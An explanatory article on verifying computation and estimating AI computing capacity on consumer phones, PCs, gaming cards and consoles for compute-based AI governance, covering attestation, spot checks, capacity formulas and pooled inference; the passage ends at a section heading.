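# Verifying computation on untrusted consumer devices for AI governance

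## What a verifier needs to know about a device it does not control

Verifying computation on consumer devices is a problem in computer security and AI policy. One party, the verifier, wants to check what a phone, laptop, gaming PC or console has computed, but somebody else owns the machine, keeps it at home and can change its software. The party that makes a claim about the computation is the prover. A prover might be a volunteer whose phone processes data overnight for a research project, or a company that coordinates a million such phones. A verifier might be the customer paying for the work, a national regulator, or an inspectorate acting for several governments. A device is "untrusted" when its owner could alter it or misreport its work and the verifier would rather not depend on the owner's honesty. The term does not imply that the owner is dishonest.

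The problem matters for AI because lawmakers and researchers now see computing power, or "compute", as a way to govern the technology. Nearly all of their proposals concern data centres.

### Counting computation

An AI model is a large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running data through the model and correcting its errors. Inference is using the finished model, for example to answer a question or label a picture. Training a leading model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the chips have to exchange data throughout. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) points out that inference needs far less traffic between chips, so consumer graphics cards can run models that only a data centre could have trained.

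A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers. Totals are in FLOP and rates are in FLOP/s. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Running at full speed throughout, one H100 would take about 320 years to reach that threshold and 10,000 would take about 12 days, though real training runs fall well short of full speed.

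A chip works faster when it uses fewer bits for each number, so a speed means little without a stated precision. Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 lists 67 trillion operations a second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 1,979 trillion at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits. The last two figures assume sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros that fall in a fixed pattern. Without it they halve, as the University of Tübingen's *H100* page notes. A table can therefore correctly list the same chip at 67, 989, 1,979 or 3,958 trillion operations a second, depending on the precision and whether the figure assumes sparsity.

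To compare unlike chips, analysts convert their performance to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, describes one method in its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, which divides a chip's theoretical 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Suppose a phone's NPU, the part of its processor built for neural networks, can do 40 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which phone makers write as 40 TOPS. The phone would equal about 0.02 of an H100, so it would take about fifty phones to match one. If the maker had counted 4-bit operations instead, and the NPU ran 8-bit operations at half that speed, it would take about a hundred. High-end gaming cards are much closer to an H100. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 100 of them equal 33 H100s on the 8-bit measure.

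### Why compute became an object of governance

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives the fullest case for governing AI through compute. AI development needs data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy a dataset or a published algorithm at almost no cost, and withdrawing the original doesn't remove the copies. A chip, however, is a physical object with finite output that only one user can occupy at a time.

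Sastry and colleagues derive three properties of compute from this. Compute is detectable because large-scale AI takes thousands of chips in buildings with heavy power and cooling. The AI chips sold worldwide by January 2026 came to more than 15 million H100-equivalents and needed over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds the chips can refuse access to them, and quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. A concentrated supply chain strengthens all three properties. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML builds.

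Ownership also helps a verifier, because companies that rent out chips keep records of their use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers rent the chips they train and run models on. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes an oversight scheme based on this arrangement, in which cloud companies record their customers' computing and check some of what the customers declare about it.

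Even in data centres, verification is weaker in practice than on paper. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, and that none has set up an independent technical check. Chip makers cannot fill this gap because, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), they can no longer see how a graphics chip is used once it has shipped.

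Most of this literature deliberately leaves out consumer devices, for two reasons. Sastry and colleagues expect smartphones to hold a large amount of inference compute, but think it unsuited to training or running the most powerful models, and too dispersed for a single actor to control most of it. They made that forecast in early 2024, and it could prove wrong. Shavit's objection is ethical and doesn't depend on the forecast. Enforcing rules exhaustively at the hardware level would mean policing what individual citizens do on their own computers, which he calls highly unacceptable. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) describes a related risk, that governments could use monitoring hardware meant for the largest models against people using their chips legitimately.

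The case for governing AI through compute only partly applies to phones. A phone is very hard to detect because it draws only a few watts from an ordinary socket, and suppliers can't exclude anyone from using it once it is sold. Its computation is partly quantifiable, since anyone can look up what the processor could do, but nobody outside the house can see how many hours it ran. The supply chain is still concentrated. Few firms make phone processors, and a firm that makes one can put a secret key inside it at the factory. Most of what a verifier can hope to learn from the device itself depends on that key.

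### The tools

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file of any length. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches the first one's. A prover can therefore hand over a hash today and the file next month, and the verifier can confirm that the file has not changed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with all the traffic that enters and leaves a data centre, so that an auditor can later demand the original data behind any fingerprint.

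A *digital signature* uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps one key private and publishes the other. Anyone can use the public key to confirm that the private key produced the signature and that the message has not changed since it was signed. The signature shows where a statement came from but does not show that it is true.

A *fresh random challenge* is an unpredictable number that the verifier sends and the prover has to include in the signed reply. Without it, a dishonest prover could record one valid reply and send it again at every later check.

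The *root of trust* is the component that the verifier trusts without checking, because every other check depends on it. On a phone, it is usually a small circuit whose first instructions and private key are fixed at manufacture. Starting from this circuit, the phone can perform *secure boot*, loading only system software that some authority has approved. Baker and colleagues note that this authority is typically the hardware vendor. *Attestation*, in which the device signs a statement about the software it is running, relies on the same key.

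A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is an area of the processor isolated from the main operating system. It is designed to let code hold keys and do calculations that the rest of the phone cannot read or alter. Data-centre chips offer a related feature called Confidential Computing, and Baker and colleagues expect current versions of it to be hackable.

### Correctness, compliance, completeness

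"Prove what your phone computed" runs together several claims. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, separates the question whether a state's declarations are correct from the question whether they are complete. Baker and colleagues adapted that division to AI, and with one addition it gives three claims:

- **Correctness:** the prover really did the declared computation, and the output is what that computation yields.
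- **Compliance:** the declared computation obeyed the rules.
- **Completeness:** there was no other computation that the prover should have declared.

The phone in the earlier example can perform 40 trillion operations a second and charges from eleven at night until seven. A project sends it 36,000 documents to sort by topic, each 1,000 tokens (word fragments) long, using a model with one billion weights. At roughly two operations per weight per token, the job requires 7.2 × 10^16 operations, which would take half an hour at the processor's rated speed. The phone returns the signed labels in the morning. The verifier reruns the whole batch on its own computer, and every label matches.

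The evidence that the labels are correct is about as strong as it could be, but it doesn't show that the job complied with the rules. If a rule forbade processing certain biological sequences and the documents contained them, the job would break the rule even if every label were right. In this case, the verifier can find out by reading the documents.

The verifier has learned nothing about completeness. The job accounts for half an hour of the eight-hour night. During the rest, the phone may have been idle or working on a second, undeclared project, and the 36,000 matching labels are equally likely either way. Even the half hour is uncertain, because the owner could have passed the documents to a gaming PC and left the phone free all night. The owner may also have a second phone that the verifier does not know about.

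More spot checks will not reveal an undeclared job, because the sample is drawn from the records the prover submitted. Spot checks can, however, test whether those records are correct, even at large scale. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* randomly chosen checks will catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. So 3,200 checks detect misreporting of 0.1% with 96% confidence, however many records there are.

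In a data centre, verifiers would establish completeness by elimination. Shavit's scheme rules out a forbidden training run partly by establishing which runs took place. The chips keep occasional snapshots of the weights in their memory, the operator has to explain the snapshots, and supply-chain monitoring ensures that no large stock of chips is missing from the verifier's list. Cankaya and colleagues would instead monitor every cable into the building. Either way, the verifier needs a complete list of machines or a physical boundary it can monitor, and it has neither for phones in people's homes.

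What a verifier needs to know depends on its purpose. A customer buying overnight computing needs only correctness. A cap on how much hardware someone owns requires a search for undeclared hardware, but not knowledge of what the declared hardware is doing. A ban on some kind of large training run requires completeness, and it is only as strong as its weakest check because, as Baker and colleagues argue, a rational cheat goes where detection is least likely. If a regime catches 96% of false declarations but only 5% of undeclared jobs, a rational violator would leave the job undeclared and face a 5% chance of being caught.

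### Who might cheat, and with what

Shavit models the prover as a "covert adversary", someone willing to break the rule only if he can still appear compliant. Ansari sorts such adversaries by their resources, into commercial, non-state and nation-state actors. For consumer devices, it is more useful to sort adversaries by what they control.

The device's owner has physical possession of the phone and controls its operating system, network connection and clock. The usual motive for cheating would be money. An owner paid by the task can return guesses, run a smaller model than the one agreed, or have another machine do the work. If the manufacturer built the chip well, the owner should not be able to extract its private key and sign with it elsewhere. One dishonest owner controls only a fiftieth of an H100's computing power, so the damage stays small unless many others use the same trick.

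An operator who coordinates many devices can hide computation without tampering with any of them, because it controls the server that assigns tasks, collects results and keeps the records. Suppose an operator has a million phones but declares only 600,000. The declared phones pass every test because they have not been tampered with. Neither have the other 400,000, but they report only to the operator. This nominally hides about 8,000 H100-equivalents without any false signatures. The phones' owners may not know what is being computed, since the operator can split a job into pieces too small for anyone to recognise.

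The manufacturer, or a state that can compel it, controls the signing keys and decides which system software counts as approved. It can therefore vouch for altered software or for phones that do not exist, and the signatures will pass because they match the manufacturer's key. Baker and colleagues suggest that a chosen verifier could approve the software instead where nobody trusts the vendor, but this would not rule out tampering with the hardware. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary tampering with a chip's design or fabrication, and software updates cannot repair such tampering later. They propose avoiding the need for a processor that both sides trust by putting passive optical splitters on the data centre's cables, so that each side can observe what it needs. It is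 hard to see an equivalent for a phone that has several radios and moves about all day.

### A phone beside a data-centre chip

Ansari argues that governance hardware need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces an inspector would find. This standard is sensible, but it requires an inspector who can get to the hardware.

Matching the nominal capacity of 10,000 H100s takes about 495,000 phones at 40 trillion operations per second each, or nearly 1.5 million if people lend them for only eight hours a day. The number of random inspections needed is almost the same for both populations. If one device in a thousand has altered hardware, and an inspector can always recognise the alteration, 3,200 checks will find at least one altered device with 96% probability. Inspecting the H100s would take some days in one building, but inspecting the phones would require appointments with 3,200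 people, any of whom may have sold or lost the phone or may refuse to take part.

A gap in a device's work records is more suspicious for a data-center chip than for a phone. An H100 is expensive, and its operator has a strong commercial reason to keep it busy, so a verifier has reason to ask why one records no work for sixteen hours a day. Power use provides evidence beyond the operator's own records. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, by Nvidia's figure, so 10,000 of them draw as much as 7 megawatts before cooling, through a metered connection. A phone that records no work for sixteen hours has most likely been in its owner's pocket, and its electricity use is too small to distinguish in the household bill.

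Ownership also differs. One company is responsible for the data centre, and a regulator can order it to keep records and allow inspections. The phones belong to a million and a half people, who use them for banking and private messages. Most of these people will have done nothing that any AI rule covers. A verifier that wanted records as complete as those it can ask of a data centre would have to know about every hour of use on every phone, including use unrelated to AI.

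## Estimating how much AI computing power consumer devices hold

An inspector can count the chips in a data centre. For consumer devices, an analyst has to build the total from sales figures, chip specifications and guesses about how people use their phones. The estimate is a product:

capacity in H100-equivalents = *N* × *R* × *s* × *a* ÷ 1,979

*N* is the number of devices in use, and *R* is their average peak rate in TOPS. The sustained share, *s*, is the fraction of that peak a device can keep up for hours without overheating. The available share, *a*, is the fraction of all device-hours that owners are able and willing to lend. Dividing by 1,979, the H100's peak rate in TOPS, converts the total to H100 equivalents. The result is the effective capacity. Leaving out *s* and *a* gives the nominal capacity, the figure headlines usually report.

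*R* should be a dense 8-bit rate, meaning one that excludes speedups from sparsity, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the main public count of data-centre chips, uses that measure. Epoch AI accepts 8-bit operations on either integers or floating-point numbers, so the integer rates that phone makers usually quote can be used.

### Five billion phones

Jarich's *What Does Elon Musk Think About AI on Smartphones?*, published by GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' trade association, calculates that the world's smartphones nominally have ten times the computing power of a future stock of five million Nvidia H200s. It rounds the 4.5 billion smartphones in use in mid-2025 up to five billion and credits every phone with the 40 TOPS that makers claim for top-end processors. It counts each H200 at 4,000 TOPS.

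The 4,000 figure for the H200 is almost certainly a sparse rating. Epoch AI notes that the H200 differs from the H100 mainly in its memory, and 4,000 is close to the H100's 8-bit rating with sparsity, which is double the dense one. At the dense rating, the phones would be twenty times ahead if their 40 TOPS is also a dense 8-bit figure, which Jarich doesn't say. Five billion phones at 40 TOPS would then equal about 101 million H100s.

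That total would be available only if everyone owned a top-end phone and ran it at full capacity around the clock. Jarich doesn't claim that they do, and he raises most of the obvious objections himself, including that very few phones in use have high-end AI processors.

The average of 5 TOPS is an assumption. If one phone in ten has a 40-TOPS processor and the other nine average 1 TOPS, the mean is 4.9. If two in ten have one, the mean rises to 8.8, so the average depends almost entirely on how many people own recent, expensive phones. At 5 TOPS, the nominal capacity falls from 101 million H100-equivalents to 12.6 million.

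Heat further reduces the computing power a phone can supply. A phone loses heat only through its case, which must stay cool enough to hold. The processor can run at its peak for a few seconds, such as to sharpen a photograph, but it has to slow down over hours of use. If the case can shed three watts indefinitely and the phone matches the efficiency of an H100 at its rated speed and power, about 2.8 TOPS per watt, the phone can sustain about 8.5 TOPS, or 21% of a 40-TOPS rating. Phone processors may be more efficient than this because their makers design them for battery life. A sustained share of 30% is therefore plausible, but it is an assumption.

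Few owners would lend a phone that wasn't plugged in, because running it at three watts for five hours would use 15 watt-hours, and a typical phone uses only about 9.3 watt-hours in a whole day. In measurements by Google, phones took 107 minutes on average to charge and then stayed plugged in, fully charged, for another 302 minutes. This suggests that a phone could compute for about five hours a day, or 21% of the time.

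An available share of 12% would therefore require 57% of the world's phone owners to lend their phones for all five hours. Networks that pay owners for phone time, such as Acurast, reach a tiny fraction of that number. A phone maker that included the software in a system update might come closer. The 12% figure is therefore better read as an upper limit on what a very powerful operator could do than as a forecast.

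Assuming 5 TOPS per phone, 30% sustained performance and 12% availability, the five billion phones are equivalent to about 450,000 H100s, less than half a percent of the figure at the start. If only 1% of owners took part, their phones would be equivalent to about 8,000 H100s.

How far off could 0.45 million be? Errors in the inputs multiply, so it helps to express each one as a factor. The count of phones might be wrong by a factor of 1.35 either way. That range takes in the four billion implied by 2021 shipments of 1.35 billion and a working life of three years, and also a higher estimate of 6.6 billion phones in use. Say the average rate could be wrong by a factor of 2.5, the sustained share by 2 and the available share by 3. If the errors are independent, the combined factor is

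*F* = exp √(Σ (ln *f*)²)

where *f* stands for each of the four factors in turn. It comes to about 5, which puts the effective capacity between 90,000 and 2.3 million H100-equivalents. A perfect census of the world's phones would only reduce *F* from 5.0 to 4.9. Knowing the available share exactly would reduce it to 3.3. An analyst with a limited budget should study when people plug in their phones and whether they would lend them, and not spend much on improving the count.

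### Laptops, gaming cards and consoles

PC makers shipped about 340 million laptops and desktops in 2021. At that rate, if each machine is used for four years, 1.36 billion would be in service. The newest laptops have faster NPUs than phones do. TWIML's *Snapdragon Summit 2025* gives 80 TOPS for the latest PC chips. Intel says in an announcement on TechPowerUp that its Lunar Lake processor will deliver more than the 40 TOPS that Microsoft's Copilot+ features require, and over three times the AI performance of the previous generation. Most PCs in service are older and have a slower NPU or none at all, so an average of 10 TOPS seems generous.

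Baker and colleagues estimate that 100 high-end gaming graphics cards equal 33 H100s, which works out to about 650 TOPS per card. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* counts 147,645 of Nvidia's A100s as 46,554 H100-equivalents, or 0.32 each. The A100 was Nvidia's main data-centre chip until late 2022. By this measure, a high-end gaming card is slightly more powerful than the chips the leading AI companies were using four years ago, though most gamers own slower cards.

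The table applies the formula to each kind of device. The phone and PC counts follow from the figures above. The gaming card and console counts, all the average rates and both shares are round-number assumptions. The available share is 12% in every row so that differences between rows come from the hardware. Laptops, desktops, gaming cards and consoles get higher sustained shares than phones because most have fans and run on mains power.

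| Device | In use | Average peak (TOPS) | Nominal H100-equivalents | Sustained | Available | Effective H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 5 billion | 5 | 12.6 million | 30% | 12% | 0.45 million |
| Laptops and desktops, without gaming cards | 1.36 billion | 10 | 6.9 million | 50% | 12% | 0.41 million |
| Gaming cards | 100 million | 200 | 10.1 million | 80% | 12% | 0.97 million |
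| Consoles | 150 million | 30 | 2.3 million | 80% | 12% | 0.22 million |

On these numbers, all the devices together have a nominal capacity of about 32 million H100-equivalents and an effective capacity of about 2 million. Gaming cards make up nearly half of the effective total, even though there are fifty phones for every card, because one card has the effective capacity of about 107 phones. Even 50 million cards would match the effective capacity of all the phones. The table isn't enough to establish how much computing power consumers hold, but it does suggest that a regulator worried about consumer hardware should look at gaming PCs first.

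The console row is the least realistic because a console runs only software that its maker has approved, so nobody can borrow consoles on a large scale without the maker's cooperation. The available share could be high if makers cooperate, but is otherwise close to zero.

### What a TOPS rating leaves out

Qualcomm's *A guide to AI TOPS and NPU performance metrics* (2024) defines TOPS as a measure of potential peak performance, based on a processor's architecture and frequency. To calculate it, an engineer counts the circuits that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, counts each multiply-and-add as two operations, and multiplies by the clock speed. A chip with 16,384 such circuits running at 1.2 billion cycles a second has a rating of 39 TOPS. The rating is calculated without running a model, and it assumes that every circuit has data to work on in every cycle.

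Precision is the easiest factor to correct for. If the manufacturer counted 4-bit operations or assumed sparsity, the analyst can usually halve the rated figure. Memory is harder, because memory limits can make a device useless for a job whatever its rating.

A weight stored in 8 bits takes up one byte, so a model with 70 billion weights needs 70 gigabytes, which just fits in the H100's 80. A gaming card with 16 gigabytes can hold less than a quarter of the model. A phone with 12 gigabytes, some of which the operating system needs, can hold a model of several billion weights at most. Fifty 40-TOPS phones match the rated speed of one H100, but they can't run the 70-billion-weight model unless somebody finds a way to split it between them.

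Even when the model fits, the processor may spend most of its time waiting for data. A language model generates one token at a time, and the chip has to read all the weights from memory for each one. A phone whose memory delivers 70 gigabytes a second can read a model with one billion 8-bit weights 70 times a second, so it generates at most 70 tokens a second. Each token takes about two billion operations, so a 40-TOPS processor would perform at most about 0.14 trillion operations a second, or 0.35% of its rating. Doubling its TOPS would not make it generate tokens faster.

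Reading is much faster than writing because the chip can process a thousand tokens of a document together, using each weight a thousand times after fetching it once. The overnight job of sorting 36,000 documents by topic could therefore come much closer to the rated speed than a chatbot on the same phone. A data-centre chip also reuses weights when it writes, by answering many users at once. This requires storing every user's conversation so far, which takes more memory than a phone can spare.

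The same problem arises with data-centre chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the world's stock of AI chips grew 2.6-fold in peak 8-bit speed but 4.6-fold on Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and the links between chips. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new tokens, according to the Russian trade-press article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). By this measure, one Nvidia GB300 equals eight H200s, though its lead in peak speed is far smaller.

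The index is also a model, and when Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3 running on GB300s, the measured throughput was about half of what the index predicted. Still, if comparisons based on peak speed can be off by a large factor between two Nvidia data-centre chips, they will be further off between an Nvidia chip and a phone, and will nearly always overstate the phone's relative performance. A phone would probably score close to zero on a workload with 262,000 tokens of stored context. The effective figures in the table allow for heat and owners' habits but not for memory, so they are too high for jobs that mostly involve generating text with a large model.

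### Set against the data centres

The chip makers that Epoch AI tracks had sold around 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chips take time to install, so about 16 million were running by then if the delay is one quarter, or about 12 million if it is two.

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Cumulative sales rose by about 4 million in the last quarter of 2025, from roughly 16 million to 20 million. If the trend continues, sales will be about 5 million in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.3 million in the second, bringing the total to around 31 million by mid-2026. This is an extrapolation from rounded figures, and Epoch AI's own estimates for individual chips mostly have 90% intervals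 running from about two-thirds of the median to 1.5 times the median.

Epoch AI's totals include Nvidia's flagship AI chips but not its gaming cards, "which are used by some AI practitioners", or its chips for self-driving cars. This omission makes sense for a project that tracks the large developers, and it means the consumer devices in the table don't overlap with Epoch AI's total. However, if a company filled a warehouse with gaming cards, neither the table nor Epoch AI's total would include them.

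The 32 million H100-equivalents in consumer devices nominally match the 31 million in AI chips sold by mid-2026. The agreement is a coincidence, given how many assumptions went into the first number, but it explains why claims about the hidden power of phones can sound impressive. A fair comparison has to discount both figures. If 80% of the data-centre chips are installed and each is available 90% of the time, with no loss for heat because the building has cooling, about 22 million H100-equivalents remain, compared with 2 million for consumer devices after discounting.

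Phones alone are best compared with individual companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. SpaceXAI had the least of the five developers in the study, at 615,000. Even with 57% of owners taking part, the world's phones would provide only 450,000. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips it makes with Google, which have the computing power of 2 million H100s.

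Consumer hardware is also improving, but more slowly. Jarich puts growth in phone sales at 1% a year, so nearly all the gain has to come from faster processors replacing old ones. TechRadar's *'The 1000 TOPS consumer'* reports that the market research firm Futuresource expects one consumer's devices to total more than 1,000 TOPS by 2030. That is half an H100 per person if the TOPS are dense 8-bit ones. Someone with a 40-TOPS phone and an 80-TOPS laptop has 120 TOPS today, and reaching 1,000 in four years would take growth of about 1.7-fold a year. Even under this optimistic forecast, consumer devices would fall behind data centres if data centres keep growing at their present rate, although consumer devices would hold several times as much computing power as they do now.

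### A shortage that phones might fill

*AI beyond data centers* (2025), a report by the consultancy Access Partnership, projects that demand for AI inference will reach 32.8 quettaFLOP a year in 2030 and that data centres will be able to supply 14.1. (A quettaFLOP is 10^30 FLOP.) The report proposes running much of the remaining 18.7 on phones, PCs, cars and other devices. It defines FLOP in one place as operations per second, but its chart shows annual totals. Only the annual reading makes sense, because supplying 18.7 quettaFLOP per second would take more than nine quadrillion H100s.

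Spread over a year, the shortfall comes to about 5.9 × 10^23 operations a second, equivalent to 300 million H100s running continuously at full 8-bit speed. Access Partnership doesn't estimate how much of this consumer devices could supply. By the formula, five billion phones running constantly at 40 TOPS each, without overheating, would cover roughly a third of the shortfall. At their effective capacity of 0.45 million H100-equivalents, they would cover about 0.15%. The phones of 2030 will be faster, and the proposal also counts on cars and PCs, but capacity would have to rise several hundredfold to cover the whole shortfall. The demand forecast is also uncertain, since it rests on a projected 125-fold growth in the computing that generative AI needs between 2024 and 2030.

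Access Partnership also claims that running AI on devices would cut electricity use by around 90%, though its totals of 507 terawatt-hours saved out of 596 work out to about 85%. It describes the models that run on devices as typically lightweight, so some of the saving may come from using smaller models rather than from running them on devices.

Google engineers found that training a very small model on Android phones used about twelve times as much energy as training it in a data centre. The model has about 10,000 weights and guesses what kind of place a phone is in. Processing ten million training examples took about 47 kilojoules in the data centre and 567 when using phones, which needed 62,500 separate sessions. The phones themselves used 186 kilojoules. The network and coordinating servers used the other 381, about two-thirds of the total, to move data and manage the sessions.

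One tiny model can't establish a general ratio. The data-centre chip was idle more than 99% of the time because the engineers hadn't tuned the job for it, so better tuning would have widened the gap. But each phone held only about 16 examples, and more data per phone would have narrowed the gap by spreading each session's overhead over more examples. The comparison also provides little evidence about inference, where a phone can answer its owner without any coordination.

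Google also counts the energy that chargers waste, which is about 2.1 watt-hours for every watt-hour a phone uses, while a cloud data centre loses only about 0.1 on cooling and power distribution. This overstates the energy that extra computing would use, because most of the waste comes from chargers left plugged in with nothing attached and from phones left on the charger after they are full. That waste happens whether or not the phone computes anything. Charging itself is between 58% and 87% efficient, so each extra watt-hour the phone uses draws between 1.15 and 1.7 watt-hours from the socket.

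For most uses, then, a company that pays for its own electricity has little reason to train on phones, but an operator who borrows phones leaves that cost to their owners. Running a phone at three watts for five hours draws at most 26 watt-hours from the socket, which costs the owner less than one cent at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. Ten million phones would use up to 260 megawatt-hours a night.

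## Judging how much of it could be pooled for inference and training

An operator can make use of ten million borrowed phones only if it can divide a job among them. Inference is easy to divide because a phone can sort one batch of documents without exchanging data with the others. In training, each machine has to incorporate updates from all the others, which makes the work hard to divide. An analyst therefore needs separate estimates of how much computation could be pooled for inference and for training.

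### How fast one device can generate text

A device generating text usually spends most of its time reading weights from memory, so the limit on its speed is

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

For most models, the number of bytes read per token equals the size of the model. A model with eight billion weights stored at 4 bits each takes up 4 gigabytes, so the phone described earlier, which reads 70 gigabytes a second, could generate at most about 17 tokens a second. That is roughly three times as fast as most people read.

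"Mixture-of-experts" models run faster than their size suggests because they use only some of their weights for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 35B A3B has 35 billion weights but uses about three billion at a time. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* lists it at 19 gigabytes when compressed to 4 bits, of which each token needs about 1.6. Apple's M3 Max laptop chip can read 400 gigabytes a second from memory (Long 2024, *Decentralized Training Looms*), which limits it to about 245 tokens a second with this model, compared with 21 for a conventional model of the same size. The device must still hold all 19 gigabytes in memory, which rules out phones.

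Long gives the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.3 terabytes a second, 47 times the phone's. This is close to the fifty-fold gap in rated speed, but the H100's advantage is much larger when it serves many users at once.

Real phones often fall well short of the ceiling. *LoRA Fine-Tuning BitNet b1.58 LLMs on Heterogeneous Edge GPUs via QVAC Fabric* (2026), from Tether, the company behind the USDT cryptocurrency, reports tests of BitNet, a Microsoft design in which each weight is −1, 0 or 1. In the most compact format, each weight takes 1.69 bits, so a model with a billion weights takes about 0.21 gigabytes. A phone that reads 70 gigabytes a second could in theory generate about 330 tokens a second with it. Tether measured 131 tokens a second on an iPhone 16, 27 on a Samsung Galaxy S25 and 8 on a Google Pixel 9.

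Those phones don't differ sixteen-fold in memory speed, so something else, most likely software, was limiting the slower ones. Tether also tried a slightly bulkier format, at 2.06 bits per weight. If memory speed were the only limit, the compact format would be about 1.2 times faster on every phone, but it was four to five times faster on the iPhone and slower on the Samsung. The formula gives a safe upper limit, but an analyst who needs an actual rate should measure it on the phone in question.

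### A whole model on each device, or one model across several

The simplest way to pool devices is to put a complete small model on each and give each one different documents to process. The devices don't communicate with each other, so slow connections hardly matter, and the total output is the sum of what they produce. If a device drops out, the server gives its documents to another.

This works only for models that fit on one phone. An operator can run a larger model by splitting its layers, the successive stages of its calculation, across several phones. The first phone holds the first few layers and passes its intermediate results to the second, and so on.

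Suppose five phones share a model with 70 billion weights, stored at 4 bits. The model takes up 35 gigabytes, so each phone holds 7 gigabytes and needs a tenth of a second to read its share. The phones have to work in turn, because the next token depends on the last one, so reading takes half a second per token. At each handover a phone sends about 16 kilobytes, which takes 2 milliseconds on a home connection, plus perhaps 40 milliseconds of internet delay. Five handovers bring the total to about 0.7 seconds per token, or 1.4 tokens a second.

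The operator can use the waiting time by running seven conversations at once, with different phones working on different conversations. The chain then produces up to ten tokens a second in total. Five phones that each ran the eight-billion-weight model separately would produce about 87 tokens a second in total. Splitting lets people run a model too large for one phone, but it doesn't make the phones faster.

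Splitting the model across phones also makes the job fragile. If each phone has a 95% chance of staying connected for an hour, a chain of five has a 77% chance of staying complete for that hour, and a chain of fifty has an 8% chance. Operators can keep spare phones holding the same layers, but this takes those phones away from other work.

Even 7 gigabytes per phone is a generous estimate. Tether could not load a seven-billion-weight BitNet model on the Galaxy S25's graphics chip because of memory allocation limits, although the model's compact version needs only about 1.9 gigabytes. Tether's *An Edge-First Generalized LLM LoRA Fine-Tuning Framework for Heterogeneous GPUs* (2025) also describes an undocumented limit in the driver for Qualcomm's Adreno 830 graphics chip. Any operation whose inputs and outputs exceeded 128 megabytes crashed, so the engineers had to split large multiplications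 into tiles.

Splitting a model across devices makes most sense for bulk work in which nobody is waiting for a reply. Prime Intellect, a company that organises AI training over the internet, split models this way in SYNTHETIC-2, a project to generate training data.

### How capable a model one gaming card can run

Pooled inference is a concern only if the models that fit on consumer devices are good. Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI found that the open-weight models that fit on one top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, matched the best models of any kind from six to twelve months earlier. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer.

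The closest thing to an update is from Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models. It reported in April 2026 that two open models small enough to run on a gaming graphics card after compression, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B, had reached the level of GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, which suggests a lag of about eight months. But the detailed comparisons used GPT-5 at its low and medium settings, so the lag behind its strongest setting was presumably longer.

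The small models also have different strengths from GPT-5. On Artificial Analysis's index of agentic work, which covers tasks carried out with tools, Qwen3.5 27B scored 55 and GPT-5 at its medium setting scored 46. On a test of how much a model knows and how well it avoids false statements, Qwen scored −42, Gemma −45 and GPT-5 −10. This weakness may be hard to remove because a model with fewer weights has less room to store facts, but an operator could partly make up for it by letting the model look things up.

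In May 2026, more memory would not have let a laptop owner run a much better open model. Hugging Face's list of open models that fit on a MacBook with 128 gigabytes of memory includes an 81-gigabyte version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, with a score of 47 on the Artificial Analysis index. Qwen3.6 27B scores 46 and takes 15 gigabytes. Very large open models do somewhat better, and Epoch AI finds that the best open models of any size have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap in cyber capabilities is six to seven months, according to an Epoch AI analysis from October.

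A small model is enough for many everyday requests. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) tested models that run on local hardware and found that their accuracy on one set of reasoning questions rose from 48.7% in April 2024 to 80.9% in August 2025. It estimates that local models could correctly answer 88.7% of the queries it studied. The memory of consumer AI hardware also grew 126-fold between 2012 and 2025, or about 45% a year, so more models fit on it over time. These results don't cover long agent sessions, which need more memory than phones have.

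### Networks already in operation

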